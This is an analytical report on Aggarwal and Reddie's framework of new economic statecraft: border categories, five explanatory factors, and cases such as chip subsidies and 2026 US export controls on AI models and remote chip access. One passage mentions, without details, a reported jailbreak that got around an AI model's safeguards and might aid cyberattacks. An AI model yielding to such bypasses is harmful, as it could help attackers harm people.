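# Vinod Aggarwal and Andrew Reddie's framework of new economic statecraft and industrial policy

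## What "new economic statecraft" means and where the idea came from

New economic statecraft, a concept from international relations, is government intervention in trade, investment and domestic industry to gain a strategic advantage over other states, above all in technologies such as artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum computing. Vinod K. Aggarwal, a professor of political science at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on international political economy, developed the concept with Andrew W. Reddie, a specialist in international security. Reddie was a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley when they published their main statement of the idea, *New Economic Statecraft* (2020), in a special issue of the Taiwanese journal *Issues & Studies* titled *The Asia-Pacific Middle Powers' Strategic Options in the Era of China–US Rivalry*.

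New economic statecraft combines two older concepts, economic statecraft and industrial policy. Economic statecraft is a government's use of economic tools for foreign-policy or security ends. Sanctions and aid are the usual examples. One state makes trade or money harder or easier to get in the hope that another will change its conduct. China did this when it raised tariffs on Mongolian mining products after a visit by the Dalai Lama. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen sectors at home, for instance through subsidies or by buying from domestic firms. The British government created British Steel out of 14 separate companies in 1967 to strengthen the steel industry, an aim that didn't depend on changing another government's behaviour.

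Aggarwal and Reddie's proposal is that the two now often belong to one policy. A government that subsidises its own chipmakers and bans chip exports to a rival is pursuing a single aim with different tools. Their shortest definition, from Aggarwal and Reddie (2024), in *Searching for global equilibrium*, is "intervention in trade and investment for foreign policy reasons". A fuller version comes from Aggarwal and Reddie (2025), in *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*, where the term means government measures that deliberately reshape market outcomes for strategic ends, particularly in sectors that matter to both economic and military power. (Zhang Xiaotong's book *New Economic Statecraft* shares the name but presents a different theory.)

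### The older ideas

The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Economic Statecraft* (1985) that states use economic tools to further their security objectives. Much of the later research examined sanctions and when they succeed in coercing a target.

Decades earlier, Albert Hirschman had explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) why such coercion can work. Suppose two countries trade, and one could easily find other suppliers and customers while the other could not. A break would hurt the second country far more, so the first can win concessions by threatening to stop trading. The leverage comes from the difference in dependence, so even a large volume of trade gives neither side leverage if both would suffer equally. Chinese sanctions fit this account. In the *Issues & Studies* article, Aggarwal and Reddie list measures against Norway, the Philippines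 and South Korea, among others, and observe that Beijing mostly picks targets over which it has an asymmetric advantage.

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in 1993 that trade can endanger a country even when no one makes a threat. Trade makes both partners richer, and a government can spend part of the extra wealth on arms, so a country that trades with a potential enemy may gain income but lose security. They called this a security externality, using the economists' term for a side effect that falls outside the bargain between buyer and seller. They concluded that states prefer to trade with allies, because the gains strengthen their own side, and restrict trade with adversaries.

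Aggarwal and Reddie adopt both lines of thought but complain that scholars of economic statecraft said little about what happens when a geopolitical rival simply develops economically. They also differ from Gowa and Mansfield, who locate the danger in the general gains from trade, so that even trade in shoes and furniture matters because it frees resources for the army. Aggarwal and Reddie worry mostly about particular technologies and the knowledge behind them. Many of these are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian and military applications, and a rival that acquires one may gain militarily however little the sale adds to its national income. This is why they also draw on the economics of innovation and its idea of a national innovation system, meaning the universities, government laboratories, companies and investors that together produce new technology. On this view, a foreign stake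 in a small start-up can matter a good deal even though it hardly shows up in trade statistics.

### Cybersecurity as the first case

The idea grew out of work on the cybersecurity industry. In *Comparative industrial policy and cybersecurity*, Aggarwal and Reddie (2018) set out a framework for comparing the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, the European Union and key European states. They asked why governments promote their cybersecurity industries, which measures they use and what drives the choice. They also asked what conflicts would arise once many governments competed in this way, and whether international cooperation could settle them. These questions about conflict and cooperation point towards the later concept because they concern the problems that one country's help for its own firms creates for other countries.

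In the US case study of *Comparative industrial policy and cybersecurity*, Aggarwal and Reddie (2018) distinguished cybersecurity companies, large technology companies and "internet-adjacent" firms, and looked for market failures among them. A market failure occurs when private buyers and sellers, left alone, provide too much or too little of something. Aggarwal and Reddie expected substantial public investment in the sector to continue. They also argued that well-established IT firms had gained a privileged lobbying role, which is a reason for caution about where such investment might go.

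In June 2019, Aggarwal and Reddie used their research to recommend a policy in a Defense One opinion piece, *The US Needs an Industrial Policy for Cybersecurity*. They based their argument on two market failures. The first was a shortage of skilled workers. They cited a projection by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the United States would lack 1.2 million cybersecurity professionals by 2022. The second was a lack of information. Firms often do not know their own weaknesses, and those that suffer a data breach avoid sharing the details because disclosure would damage their reputation.

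The information problem is the more convincing of the two. A firm that hides a breach protects its reputation but leaves other firms exposed to the same attack, and the market does not correct this. A shortage of workers may only mean that wages and training have not yet caught up with demand. Aggarwal and Reddie called the shortage "intractable" but did not explain in the short piece why higher pay would not end it.

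The US government was already buying security services from American firms and investing in start-ups through In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund linked to the intelligence agencies. Defense One's contributors wanted additional spending, more money for research and training, and clearer rules on sharing information. They acknowledged that companies may refuse to share proprietary information, that import and export rules can cut firms off from more experienced ones abroad, and that businesses can move to whichever country regulates least.

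They also noted that industries had often invoked national security on weak grounds. In the 1950s, American wool producers sought protection by arguing that up to 200 million woollen blankets could help the population survive an atomic war. Oil companies successfully lobbied for import quotas in the same decade, which drained American reserves and, in Aggarwal and Reddie's account, contributed to the price spike of 1973.

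In 2019 the justification was still mainly economic, namely that the market supplied too little cybersecurity. Rivalry between states soon became central. In *What's Economics Got to Do With It?*, an interview with a University of California research institute, Aggarwal (2020) connected his industrial policy work with Reddie to great-power competition. He doubted the familiar contrast between a market-based America and a state-led China. He said that Beijing does control more of the research within its borders, but that governments everywhere manipulate markets to their benefit. He gave In-Q-Tel as an American example.

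The change of justification matters because the two tests can lead to different conclusions. A market may work well by an economist's standards and still leave a country dependent on a rival for an essential component, while a market failure may have no bearing on any rivalry.

### The argument of the 2020 article

Aggarwal and Reddie argue that security specialists and economists have both paid little attention to how economic policy shifts the balance of power. When the 2018 US National Defense Strategy announced the return of long-term strategic competition between nations, security specialists responded by writing about arms control, Russia's conduct in Ukraine and Chinese operations in the South China Sea. Economists asked whether President Trump's tariffs would reduce the trade deficit and what they would cost consumers. In their Issues & Studies article, Aggarwal and Reddie propose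 studying relations between governments and firms, because firms finance and build much of the technology that armed forces depend on. A government that wants to stay ahead militarily has to support, steer or restrain those firms.

Aggarwal and Reddie argue that policies that worked in the American trade disputes with Japan in the 1980s do not translate into a response to China, because China is a military competitor, whereas Japan was an ally that had no nuclear weapons and relied on the United States for its defence. Many commentators had looked to those disputes for guidance on China because Japanese industry also seemed threatening at the time. The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in 1991 that Americans had stopped worrying about missile vulnerability and started worrying about semiconductor vulnerability. Job losses and the trade deficit therefore cannot settle policy towards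 China, since the security problem would remain even if both were zero. The argument also implies, though Aggarwal and Reddie do not spell this out, that the same semiconductor subsidy could be ordinary industrial policy when the competitor is Japan and new economic statecraft when it is China.

The rest of the authors' case concerns technology. They name quantum computing, additive manufacturing (3D printing), artificial intelligence, gene editing and cybersecurity as fields whose military potential had received too little attention. They reject technological determinism, arguing that new technologies raise political problems but do not determine how those problems are resolved.

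Aggarwal and Reddie then widen the list of tools. In their account, economic statecraft includes industrial policy for strategically important sectors, trade policy towards foreign competitors, regulation that forbids market activities or attaches conditions to them, and sanctions. Sanctions remain part of the concept but are no longer central to it. How much a government intervenes, and by what means, depends on the international system, domestic and bureaucratic politics, and relations between government and business. Aggarwal and Reddie acknowledge that they do not work out the causal links among these. They later developed this part into a model with five factors.

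The evidence runs from China to the countries that reacted to it. Beijing promoted its own firms at home while Chinese companies and funds bought into foreign technology businesses, and other governments then tightened their control over foreign investment:

- The United States passed a law in 2018 that extended security reviews to minority stakes in American companies, including those held by venture capital funds.
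- Germany lowered the threshold for reviewing purchases in security-sensitive sectors from 25 to 10 percent in the same year.
- Japan went from 10 percent to 1 percent for strategic sectors in late 2019.
- South Korea relied more on punishment. In November 2018 prosecutors indicted nine people at a Samsung supplier for leaking flexible-display technology to a Chinese firm.

Governments with such different traditions moved the same way within about two years, which is good evidence that something was happening beyond sanctions. It is weaker evidence about causes, because Aggarwal and Reddie chose cases in which governments intervened and present them as examples for further examination. They mention in passing that Japan opened its market to foreign cybersecurity products because it lacked capacity of its own, so a government can also respond to a strategic weakness by letting foreign suppliers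 in. They do not examine when states choose to do this.

By the paper's conclusion, the concept covers every economic tool with which a government can affect its strategic position. Read literally, that might include schools and most of the tax code. Aggarwal and Reddie narrowed the definition in 2025, counting domestic measures such as subsidies only if a government deploys them with an explicit strategic intent. This helps, but the definition then depends on motives, which are hard to verify, since even the wool producers had a strategic reason to offer.

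### How new is it?

Some of Aggarwal and Reddie's own statements are hard to reconcile with the word "new". In the Issues & Studies article, they describe China as having "long been an exponent of new economic statecraft" and say that Tokyo has long used economic statecraft to direct public investment into strategic sectors. They conceded more in *Putting Biden's "New Economic Statecraft" in Context* (Aggarwal and Reddie 2023), a commentary on American policy. A section titled "Old Wine in New Bottles" cites precedents including American trade laws of 1962 and 1974 and Sematech, a semiconductor consortium that government and industry set up in 1987.

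Aggarwal and Reddie argue that the United States and China now both manage their economic relations more coherently and systematically than before. They had made a similar argument in *Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century* (Aggarwal and Reddie 2021), which examines industrial policy, trade restrictions and new investment rules. They wrote that governments had used many of these instruments before, but now sought advantage in strategic sectors more systematically. This is plausible for the years after 2017. It is less clear that governments are also more systematic now than they were during the Cold War, and Aggarwal and Reddie offer no measure of coherence that would allow the comparison.

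The political scientist Linda Weiss argues that current American economic statecraft continues a Cold War practice. She first presented her version of the concept at a Berkeley workshop in October 2019 and published it in the 2021 journal issue that Aggarwal and Reddie introduced. Her article, *Re-emergence of Great Power Conflict and US Economic Statecraft* (Weiss 2021), found American policy more consistent with statecraft than with industrial policy. She developed the argument in *Reviving Economic Statecraft for National Security*, published in American Affairs in 2024. She argues that after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American defence agencies and private companies built a system for producing advanced technology to outflank a hostile rival. In her account, Washington remained unenthusiastic about industrial policy throughout. The system weakened once the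 Soviet threat receded, and China's technology plans of 2015 revived it.

Weiss distinguishes economic statecraft from industrial policy by the government's motive. Industrial policy seeks competitiveness, while economic statecraft responds to an external threat, with any gain in productivity or profits a welcome side effect. She applies the distinction to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American semiconductor production. The first award went to a defence contractor, and one of the law's sponsors said national security was the main reason for the law. Weiss asks whether Congress would have passed it if it had not been worried about China.

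Weiss also considers the suspicion that security arguments are a cover for commercial interests, and replies that leading chipmakers lobbied against the restrictions on China. That reply works for export controls, which cost those firms sales. It is weaker for the subsidies, because Weiss also reports that more than six hundred semiconductor companies had submitted statements of interest by February 2024.

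This disagreement is partly about words. Aggarwal and Reddie treat industrial policy as one of the tools of statecraft, so a subsidy can be both. Weiss separates the two by purpose, although she too calls them complementary. The label still affects how one judges the results. Weiss considers the semiconductor programme limited as industrial policy because it does little for manufacturing beyond the chip plants themselves, but its success as statecraft depends on whether it secures advanced chips for defence and critical commercial needs.

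Weiss has the stronger case on the history, at least for the United States. Aggarwal and Reddie themselves describe how Washington protected and subsidised its aerospace industry during the Cold War to stay ahead of the Soviets. But little trade or investment crossed between the two Cold War blocs, as T. J. Pempel recalls elsewhere in the Issues & Studies volume, whereas the United States and China are major trading partners as well as rivals. Restricting a rival now also means restricting the customers and suppliers of one's own firms. This interdependence is arguably a better reason to call the present version new than a gain in coherence that nobody has measured.

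## How the framework classifies government measures

Between 2020 and 2025, Aggarwal and Reddie changed how they classify the tools of new economic statecraft. They first sorted measures by their familiar policy names, and later by how they work, which they describe by each measure's relation to the national border. The later classification adds international agreements, extraterritorial laws, and a rule for measures that do several things at once.

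### From policy names to borders

The four instruments in the 2020 Issues & Studies article (industrial policy, trade policy, regulation and sanctions) overlap. A government that blocks a foreign takeover of a chipmaker is regulating an investment, but it may also be protecting a domestic industry as part of its industrial policy. In discussing China, Aggarwal and Reddie also began to draw another division, between Beijing's control of its domestic market and its activity abroad.

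In 2021 they used three groups instead: industrial policy, trade restrictions and investment rules. By then they were asking whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) could still restrain governments. The trade restrictions included the tariffs that the Trump administration had placed on steel and aluminium on national-security grounds. Britain, one of the countries tightening investment rules, expected its proposals to put about 200 deals a year under review and to require changes in about 50. Sanctions no longer had their own group, and they discussed international agreements mainly as a possible way to limit economic statecraft.

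By 2025 such agreements had become a tool of new economic statecraft. Aggarwal and Reddie now argue that a government can use a new international standard, such as one for 5G security or AI ethics, to its advantage as much as it can use a tariff. They adapted their three border categories from research on trade policy and intend the three together to cover every measure.

At-the-border measures control the flow of goods, services, capital and technology into or out of a country, and they treat foreign and domestic businesses differently. Tariffs and quotas are the traditional examples. The important ones in technology disputes are export controls, such as a ban on selling advanced chips or surveillance software to a rival, and investment screening, which lets a government block a foreign purchase on security grounds. Both can deny a rival the benefits of a country's technology, while a tariff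 mostly protects domestic producers from foreign competition.

Behind-the-border measures build domestic capacity. They include grants, tax breaks, cheap loans, government purchases from local firms, and spending on research or training. Most industrial policy falls into this category. A government that pays for new chip plants may not break any trade rule at the border, but the extra capacity can create a surplus that affects producers in other countries.

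Beyond-the-border measures change the rules under which firms and governments operate abroad. Some are set by agreement between countries. Aggarwal and Reddie's example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, in which a few countries set norms for digital commerce and for moving data across borders. Others apply a country's own law to people outside it. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation led companies around the world that handled Europeans' data to change their practices. Aggarwal and Reddie warn that this approach can backfire, because companies may decide that a heavily regulated market isn't worth serving.

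The US foreign direct product rule extends domestic law more coercively. The US government uses it to require licences for certain goods that foreign companies make outside the United States with American technology or software. A Taiwanese factory that makes advanced chips on American equipment may need US permission to sell them to a Chinese customer. Aggarwal and Reddie describe the goods as containing American technology, but the rule depends on the technology used to make them. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain American components.

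The beyond-the-border category includes both treaties that members chose to sign and controls that foreign factories never accepted. Aggarwal and Reddie acknowledge that standards work through consensus while tariffs coerce, but they have no subcategory for this difference. A count of a country's beyond-the-border measures would therefore show little about whether it was persuading other states or compelling them.

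The three categories also probably don't cover everything. In the Issues & Studies article, Aggarwal and Reddie reported a US Defense Department unit's finding that Beijing also acquires foreign technology through cyber-theft. Such theft builds domestic capacity, but it takes place abroad and neither filters anything at the border nor changes anyone's rules. One could exclude espionage on the grounds that it isn't economic policy, but that would leave out one of the ways China obtains intellectual property by Aggarwal and Reddie's own account.

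### Overlaps and the primary mechanism

Many measures work in more than one way. A subsidy can keep out imports almost as well as a tariff, because it makes the domestic product cheaper. Investment screening affects how a domestic industry develops, and allies can coordinate it. Aggarwal and Reddie classify a policy by its primary mechanism and treat its other consequences as secondary effects. They therefore count a subsidy as a behind-the-border measure and investment screening as an at-the-border measure.

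Aggarwal and Reddie's hardest example to classify is China's inspection of imported food. They cite research by Sung Eun Kim, Rebecca Perlman and Grace Zeng, who found that Chinese regulators systematically used health standards to "punish states that act against China's interest". Inspectors rejected shipments on dubious grounds after the exporting country displeased Beijing. Aggarwal and Reddie place this practice in all three categories. The health standard is a domestic regulation, the rejection keeps goods out, and China uses it to send a message to a foreign government.

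Aggarwal and Reddie don't say which mechanism is primary, but under their rule the answer is fairly clear. The practice is an at-the-border measure, because the exporter loses money when its goods cannot enter, and without that loss its government would face no pressure. The health standard is the legal pretext. The message to the foreign government is the purpose, and it doesn't obviously belong beyond the border, since China is trying to change one government's conduct rather than the rules of the food trade. Aggarwal and Reddie seem to have confused the measure's aim with its mechanism.

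### Two American measures from 2026

Two recent US export controls test the rule on technology that crosses borders without a shipment. Aggarwal and Reddie's 2025 article predates both, and Reddie's commentary on the earlier control doesn't use the border categories. The classifications below are this report's own, based on their rule.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter requiring Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice and switched the models off for everyone. Officials had heard from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddie's *Commerce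 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the controls still applied to everyone else. The department withdrew all the controls a few days later, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

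An export licence is a standard at-the-border tool, and this one controlled who could have access. But no controlled object left the country. Reddie points out that the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on American servers while customers abroad use the model remotely. The order even applied to a foreign national in California. Aggarwal and Reddie define at-the-border measures by a place, the point of entry or exit, and a mechanism, the filtering of access. The order fits only the mechanism, but because they classify measures by mechanism, it still counts as an at-the-border measure, with nationality taking the place of the physical border.

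Lawyers questioned whether export law covers such access at all. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it novel to treat a model itself as a controlled item. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. The Harvard Law Review blog carried an essay on whether a provider has "exported" anything when a model answers a foreigner's prompt. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A court could find the order unlawful without changing its category, because the category depends on what the measure does, not on the statute behind it. This is an advantage over the 2020 list, which would first require deciding whether the order was trade policy or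 regulation.

The secondary effects were largely behind the border. American customers also lost access to the models, and Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases, which comes close to domestic product regulation.

The November measure is harder to classify because it contains several controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, set out new licence requirements for advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November, a seller has needed a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, because it did not consider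 them the same security threat.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the scope of this requirement in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. Operators must combine the totals of linked data centres that work as one. The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived, even if its owner took no part in the original sale. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are often exempt from US export controls, but the bureau removed that exemption for anyone who knows of a prohibited use.

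If an American company wants to ship chips to a data centre in Malaysia, the licence controls which goods leave the United States, so it is an at-the-border measure. If the data centre already owns the chips and wants to rent them to a Chinese AI company, Washington is regulating a transaction between two foreign businesses. That is a beyond-the-border measure, much like the foreign direct product rule, whose worldwide scope for advanced chips the bureau kept. The bureau also said it would consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, which puts pressure on foreign governments to police their own data centres.

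The data-centre control is probably mainly a beyond-the-border measure. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) Shipments to China were already controlled, so the rule mainly adds limits on what foreign operators may do with their machines. Another part of the regulation, mainly an at-the-border measure, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting conditions, so a secondary effect may be to favour American cloud companies over local ones.

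Both cases expose a gap in the overlap rule. Aggarwal and Reddie don't say whether to classify a whole regulation or each control within it, and the choice changes how the November measure is classified. Classifying each control separately makes more sense. Aggarwal and Reddie also need a way to tell a filter with worldwide reach from an extraterritorial rule, since both restrict access. One workable test is whose conduct the government regulates. In June it chiefly regulated the conduct of an American company, while the November controls also bind foreign data-centre operators.

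### Telling statecraft from ordinary intervention

The border categories sort measures after someone has decided that they are statecraft. Breslin and Nesadurai (2023), in *Economic statecraft, geoeconomics and regional political economies*, question that decision in research on economic statecraft generally. Governments have long restricted trade and directed finance, and scholars have long studied this without calling it statecraft, so the concept has to add something. Statecraft may use the same tools as ordinary development policy and have some of the same results, but its motive should differ, as in Weiss's account.

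Researchers often assume the motive, especially when they study China. Breslin and Nesadurai describe a circular argument in which an observer sees that a Chinese company's investment abroad has made China stronger and takes this as proof that the state planned it. They mention the Chinese appliance maker Midea, whose purchase of the German robotics firm Kuka in 2016–17 caused alarm in Germany even though Midea is a private company. The same purchase by a firm from another country might have been seen as ordinary business. The contributors to their special issue found plenty of government action in other Asian states but had trouble identifying a strategic objective behind it.

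Breslin and Nesadurai propose studying motives and objectives, actions and tools, and outcomes and consequences separately. Aggarwal and Reddie's categories deal almost entirely with tools. Calling a subsidy a behind-the-border measure describes how it works, but not why the government chose it or whether it succeeded. Outcomes need separate study because a failed attempt still counts as statecraft, and a company's success doesn't prove that its government had a strategy. Breslin and Nesadurai report that even Japan and South Korea, which both have a record of effective industrial policy, seem to have overestimated how far their companies would cooperate.

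Aggarwal and Reddie address the problem of motive with their 2025 test of explicit strategic intent, but they state no equivalent test for the other two categories. Border measures also need a test of this kind. Few people, for example, would call the 2018 US tariffs on washing machines a contest for strategic advantage.

The test for strategic intent is only useful if "explicit" means that outside evidence can establish the intent. Governments can invent a strategic purpose as easily as the American wool producers did, and they can also conceal a real one. WTO rules encourage false claims of a strategic purpose because they allow exceptions for essential security interests. Chinese food inspectors, by contrast, have an incentive to conceal such a purpose. They cite health as their reason, so a test that relied on declared intent would exclude Aggarwal and Reddie's own example.

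Such evidence can come from the pattern of decisions. If inspectors reject more food from a country after a diplomatic quarrel, while the food's quality and the published standards stay the same, retaliation is a better explanation than health. Evidence can also come from a measure's design. The November controls target companies from particular countries, and the bureau exempted a commercial use that it considered harmless. Both choices fit its stated concern that rivals could use the computing power for weapons and cyber-espionage, so by this standard the controls are economic statecraft.

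The June order is a more doubtful case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown found some support for this in the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws, but noted that no one had used those grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The order shut out Canadians and Anthropic's own staff, so it was much wider than a concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence would require. The jailbreak report suggests another motive, to stop anyone from misusing a faulty product, which would make the order closer to emergency safety regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*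 (2026) recorded a suspicion that the government was singling out a company it had already designated a supply chain risk in February.

Records of how officials reached the decision might settle the matter. A congressional letter of 18 June asked the Commerce Department what its legal authority was and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

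## Five factors that explain when and how states intervene

The border categories describe what a measure does. Aggarwal and Reddie use five factors to explain why a government adopts it: market conditions, domestic politics, the characteristics of the technology, international regimes and the distribution of power between states. They first set out this model in a 2020 paper on security of supply, and the fullest version is in their 2025 article in *Business and Politics*, a journal that Aggarwal edits. They criticise earlier theories for tending to emphasise a single dimension, such as security externalities or domestic politics. Their model is meant to explain both how likely a government is to intervene and which tools it will choose.

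### Market conditions

Aggarwal and Reddie identify three features of an industry that matter: how hard it is for new firms to enter, how many firms compete, and whether the country can rely on its supplies. They treat ease of entry as close to a "master variable". If new companies can start production quickly, a government has little reason to fear losing a supplier, because another will take its place. Entry is harder when customers are loyal to existing brands, the technology is difficult, regulations such as taxi licences keep newcomers out, or large producers have much lower costs per unit. A fighter jet, for example, costs less to build if the manufacturer sells more of them, so governments often promote sales abroad.

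Economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry. An industry of four firms with 25 percent each scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Economists usually advise governments to enforce antitrust law in concentrated industries. Many governments, including France's and more recently China's, have instead promoted a "national champion", a domestic firm large enough to compete with foreign giants. Concentration can therefore lead a government to restrain big firms or to create one, and the nationality of the dominant firms probably matters as much as their number.

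The concern about supplies follows from Hirschman's account of unequal dependence. After the United States restricted sales of chips and the lithography machines that print them, China worked harder to make its own. Western governments have stockpiled rare earth minerals because they depend on China for them.

Aggarwal and Reddie expect little strategic intervention in markets that are easy to enter and have many competitors and secure supplies. If a market is weak on any one of these, they expect that the government will likely support its own firms.

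### Domestic politics

Governments facing the same market may act differently. Aggarwal and Reddie explain this partly by distinguishing strong states from weak ones. A strong state has a capable bureaucracy that can make coherent policy despite lobbying, so it can sustain a long-term technology programme. In a weak state, private interests capture policy or divided institutions prevent coordination.

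The distinction between strong and weak states explains the quality of intervention better than its amount. According to Aggarwal and Reddie, lobbying may lead a weak state to protect an uncompetitive industry or to leave large technology companies unregulated. A weak state could easily intervene more often than a strong one.

Firms' responses matter too. Aggarwal and Reddie rely on Ling Chen and Miles Evers, who argued in 2023 that companies cooperate when a policy serves their economic interests and resist when it doesn't. A company that earns a lot in a rival country will lobby against a ban on sales there or look for a way around it. The same company may move its supply chain home if the government pays for the move. Weiss's account fits this argument well, since it describes American chipmakers opposing export restrictions but seeking subsidies. It also suggests that a state's strength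 varies with the policy, as Washington can look strong when it hands out money and weak when it tries to stop exports.

Laws and ideas also limit which tools states can use. When free-market thinking prevailed, the US government supported new technology through defence contracts and research grants, which attracted less opposition than open industrial policy. Democracies usually need a broad justification, such as national security, for large interventions. An authoritarian government faces less public pressure but may have motives of its own. For example, it might fund surveillance technology to control its population as well as to compete abroad.

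### Technology

According to Aggarwal and Reddie, dual use is arguably the most important technological trigger. They cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe's work on 3D printing in nuclear technology. Other countries can't easily tell whether a printer is making civilian or weapons parts, so a cautious government assumes a rival's civilian progress may become military progress. It can respond by denying the rival access, usually through export controls, or by speeding up its own research.

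Spillovers, the effects of a technology on people other than its buyers and sellers, are harder to interpret. A government may subsidise research that benefits the whole economy, because private firms can't charge for all the benefits and so do too little of this research. But if the benefits cross borders easily, the government may prefer to stay open and profit from other countries' discoveries. Harmful spillovers, such as a loss of privacy, usually lead to regulation. Marc Busch, whose work on high-technology trade Aggarwal and Reddie use, also found that governments are more willing to intervene when the gains will stay with domestic firms.

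States have more at stake in technologies with many uses, because a country that falls behind in a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, falls behind in many industries at once. A specialised machine tool attracts governments' attention mostly when it is a chokepoint, meaning that others need it and few can supply it.

A government's role also changes as a technology matures. At first private investors may hold back, so the state pays for basic research. Later it sets standards, polices monopolies or protects domestic firms. The US government, for example, first funded the internet through a defence research agency, then regulated it, and now tries to protect it from foreign cyberattacks.

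The last characteristic is fixed cost, the money a producer must spend before selling anything. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argued that the effects of a technology on world politics depend on its nature and on how far the public sector drives it. Nuclear weapons and the internet were the main cases. Aggarwal and Reddie turn Drezner's distinctions into a forecast of how governments will treat a technology:

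| | Public sector leads | Private sector leads |
|---|---|---|
| **High fixed costs** | Nuclear and space programmes. The state funds and directs the work. | Civilian aircraft and pharmaceuticals. The state regulates a few powerful firms and subsidises what the market neglects. |
| **Low fixed costs** | Some basic research. Such cases are rare and seldom strategic. | Consumer software. The state lets the market lead and regulates harmful effects. |

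The left-hand column can't predict much, because it covers technologies that governments lead, and public leadership is already state intervention. The right-hand column does predict that governments will subsidise costly private technologies more than cheap ones.

### International regimes

An international regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states accept in one area, such as trade. Aggarwal and Reddie expect a strong regime to discourage unilateral action by exposing a government to legal challenges and diplomatic trouble. The regime may also give the government another way to reach its goal. Where rules are weak or missing, states act alone or in small coalitions.

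Regimes also influence which tools states choose. WTO rules limit export subsidies and let countries retaliate against subsidies that harm them. Governments that subsidise chip plants therefore present the money as support for domestic capacity and avoid mentioning exports. Aggarwal and Reddie write that the WTO has no specific rules against export bans, which left the United States and its allies free to coordinate their chip controls outside any global institution.

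Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade generally prohibits export bans, with some exceptions, and governments usually defend their technology controls under the security exception. Aggarwal and Reddie are right that governments were fairly free to act, but this was because the exception is broad, not because there was no rule. A researcher who applied the model by only counting rules would therefore rate this regime as stronger than it is.

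### The distribution of power

Aggarwal and Reddie conclude that rivalry between major powers makes intervention more likely, mostly by increasing the weight of the other factors. Governments worry more about a foreign supplier or a dual-use technology when they expect conflict. During the Cold War, the United States supported its aerospace industry in response to Soviet rivalry. In the 1990s it had no comparable rival and was more relaxed. The Clinton administration, for example, allowed exports of encryption technology. Rivalry also affects smaller powers. Several European countries restricted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei partly because of pressure from the United States.

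The current rivalry also involves a rising power that may overtake the leading one, a situation Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim analysed in their 2018 article *The Innovation Imperative*. According to a summary by Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, they argue that a rising state can acquire technology in three ways. It can make the technology by supporting domestic producers, buy or license it from foreigners, or take it through anything from reading open sources to espionage. Its progress can then harm the dominant state's security, which Kennedy and Lim call a negative security externality. It can also threaten the international order that the dominant state prefers, which they call a negative order externality.

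Aggarwal and Reddie use "innovation imperative" to mean the pressure this puts on the dominant state to intervene. They also merge the two harms by describing negative order externalities as threats to the military or economic balance behind the existing order. It would be better to keep the two harms separate. For example, a Chinese lead in setting telecoms standards might weaken American influence without giving China a better weapon, and the sensible response would probably be a rival standard rather than an export ban.

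Aggarwal and Reddie acknowledge that counting major powers is a crude way to measure the international system. China grew enormously between 1991 and 2010 while most people still counted one superpower. They take this criticism from Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, who instead look at how concentrated power is among states. In *Technological change and the international system* (Milner and Solstad 2021), they examined two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated. They also linked government policies that promote adoption to concern about rising international competition. This is good systematic evidence that the distribution of power affects technology policy, but it concerns the spread of technology and does little to explain when states will try to stop that spread.

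### Chip plants, mobile apps and AI

Aggarwal and Reddie illustrate the effect of fixed costs by comparing semiconductor plants with mobile apps. A modern chip plant needs enormous investment and rare expertise. Private firms led the industry in the United States and later in Taiwan and South Korea, but governments helped with infrastructure, education and subsidies. Other states now fund their own plants. App development did not need such help, because almost anyone could start. Governments became involved later, mainly to regulate data security.

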